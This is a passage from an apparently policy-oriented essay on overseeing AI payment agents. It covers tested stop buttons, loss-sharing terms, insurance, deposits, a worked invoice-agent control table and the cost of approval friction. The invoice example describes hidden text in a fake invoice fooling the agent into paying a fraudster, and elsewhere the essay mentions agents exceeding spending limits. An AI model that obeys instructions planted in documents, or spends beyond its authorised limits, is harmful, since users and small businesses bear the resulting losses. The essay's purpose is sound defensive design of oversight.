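**The named person would need a tested way to stop the agent.** In August 2012, faulty trading software at the American broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody had acted on them. When staff tried to fix the problem, they made the losses worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working.

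A stop button that nobody has tried might fail in the same way. A company can test one by starting a harmless payment, pressing the button, and checking that the payment doesn't arrive. The test should cover any sub-agents and saved card details, and whoever is on duty at night should do it at least once. Testing takes perhaps 15 minutes a quarter, and some work is lost while the agent is off. A working button can limit a long series of mistakes, but a single instant payment will usually go through before anyone can press it.

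### Sharing the loss

In the earlier example with a clear approval screen, both sides had a reason to take care if the provider paid between 13% and 60% of the loss. Britain's rules on authorised push payment fraud similarly split the refund equally between the bank that sent the money and the bank that received it. Before that, the receiving bank had much less reason to care about a fraudster's account, since somebody else bore the loss. For agents, a contract could make the provider pay in full when the agent breaks a recorded limit, and pay half when it stays within the limits but misreads the request. The user would pay the first $20 or so. Misreadings would cause most of the disputes, because the two sides would have to agree on what the request meant. A sentence describing the task, which the user approved on a trusted surface, would help settle them.

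Card networks could put terms like these in their rules, as they did with chargebacks. Mastercard is preparing for agents that go on a spending spree, according to Umoh, in *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*

Insurance spreads the cost and could reward careful providers with lower premiums, but its effect on their behavior may be modest. MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded that cyber insurance had done less to improve companies' security than its supporters had hoped. A bad model update could also make thousands of agents fail on the same day, so an insurer can't count on most customers going a year without a claim, as a car insurer usually can.

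A deposit ensures money is available even if the provider goes out of business. Suppose a provider runs 5,000 agents, each with a limit of $2,000 a month. A deposit of $100,000 would cover 50 users who lost their full limit, but the worst case is $10 million. Requiring a deposit that large would keep small providers out of the market, so a modest deposit combined with insurance seems more sensible. Deposits and insurance protect the user from the loss, but they don't make anyone look at the payments.

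### An invoice agent with these measures

Suppose RUSI's microbusiness, whose agent paid £950 on a fake invoice, handles 60 invoices a month, averaging £250. A set of measures for it might look like this:

| Measure | Setting | Role it strengthens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate account | At most £4,000, refilled weekly | Account holder |
| Approved payees | Suppliers whose bank details the owner has checked | Authoriser |
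| Cap and expiry | £1,000 per invoice, renewed every 90 days | Authoriser |
| Hold on new bank details | The owner phones the supplier on a number already on file | Overseer |
| Test request | One false change of bank details a month | Overseer |
| Stop button | The owner and the bookkeeper can each use it, and try it every quarter | Overseer |
| Refund terms | The provider pays if the agent breaks a limit | Loss-bearer |

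The bank, or software that the agent can't change, has to enforce the first three. The hidden text in the fake invoice can still fool the agent, but the fraudster's account isn't on the list, so the payment stops and the owner is asked specifically whether this supplier has changed its bank details.

Under the rule, the agent should ask. If one such change in 20 is fraudulent and a phone call would expose 80% of the frauds, asking about a £950 invoice prevents an expected loss of £38, while a five-minute call costs £1.67 at £20 an hour. For a routine £250 invoice payable to a known account, a mistake might cost only £20 after the supplier returns the overpayment. With *p* = 0.5% and *d* = 60%, asking would prevent an expected loss of 6p and cost about 8p, so the agent should pay without asking.

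Three phone calls, one test, a share of the quarterly stop drill and a five-minute look at the account each week take about 45 minutes a month and cost about £15. Paying 60 invoices by hand at three minutes each takes three hours. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a small firm can afford real oversight if it checks changes instead of every payment.

These controls have gaps. A dishonest supplier on the approved list could send inflated invoices for £990. A fraudster who had taken over the supplier's phone line as well as its email would still pass the phone check. If the bookkeeper has left and the owner is on a plane, nobody can press the stop button, and the £4,000 balance limits the damage.

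### The cost of friction

One objection is that enough caps, delays and questions leave no reason to use an agent. Wagman makes a version of this objection when complaining about agents that are only a faster checkout button. One person Zhou and colleagues interviewed would "rather do it myself" than check every step.

Supervising agents appears to be unpopular. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 Reddit posts by users of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on people's own computers. In posts about what the agent delivered, users usually got what they cared about, but in posts about supervising it, they mostly didn't. A language model labelled the posts, and Reddit users may not be typical. Still, the finding fits the approval experiments and is a reason to rely on limits before asking the person questions.

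The objection is weaker for ordinary shopping, though, because most of the work is finding the right product. If an agent saves ten minutes of searching and the user spends 15 seconds approving the purchase, the user still saves 97.5% of that time. In the confirmation study, 77% of participants disagreed that checkpoints disrupted their work. An occasional question about something important seems tolerable, at least when the person is at their desk.

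The wait for a user's answer is often a bigger problem than the effort of answering. A question that takes 15 seconds to answer can hold up a purchase for eight hours if the user is asleep. Someone who wants an agent to buy concert tickets at 3 a.m. should be able to accept the risk of a purchase without final approval in advance, with a cap on the price and a list of acceptable seats.

Reviewing every purchase is impractical when the payments are very small. An agent that buys 2,000 pieces of data a day at a tenth of a cent each spends only $2, but reviewing them at 15 seconds each would take more than eight hours. For these purchases, a daily cap of $5 and a monthly check of the total would be enough oversight.
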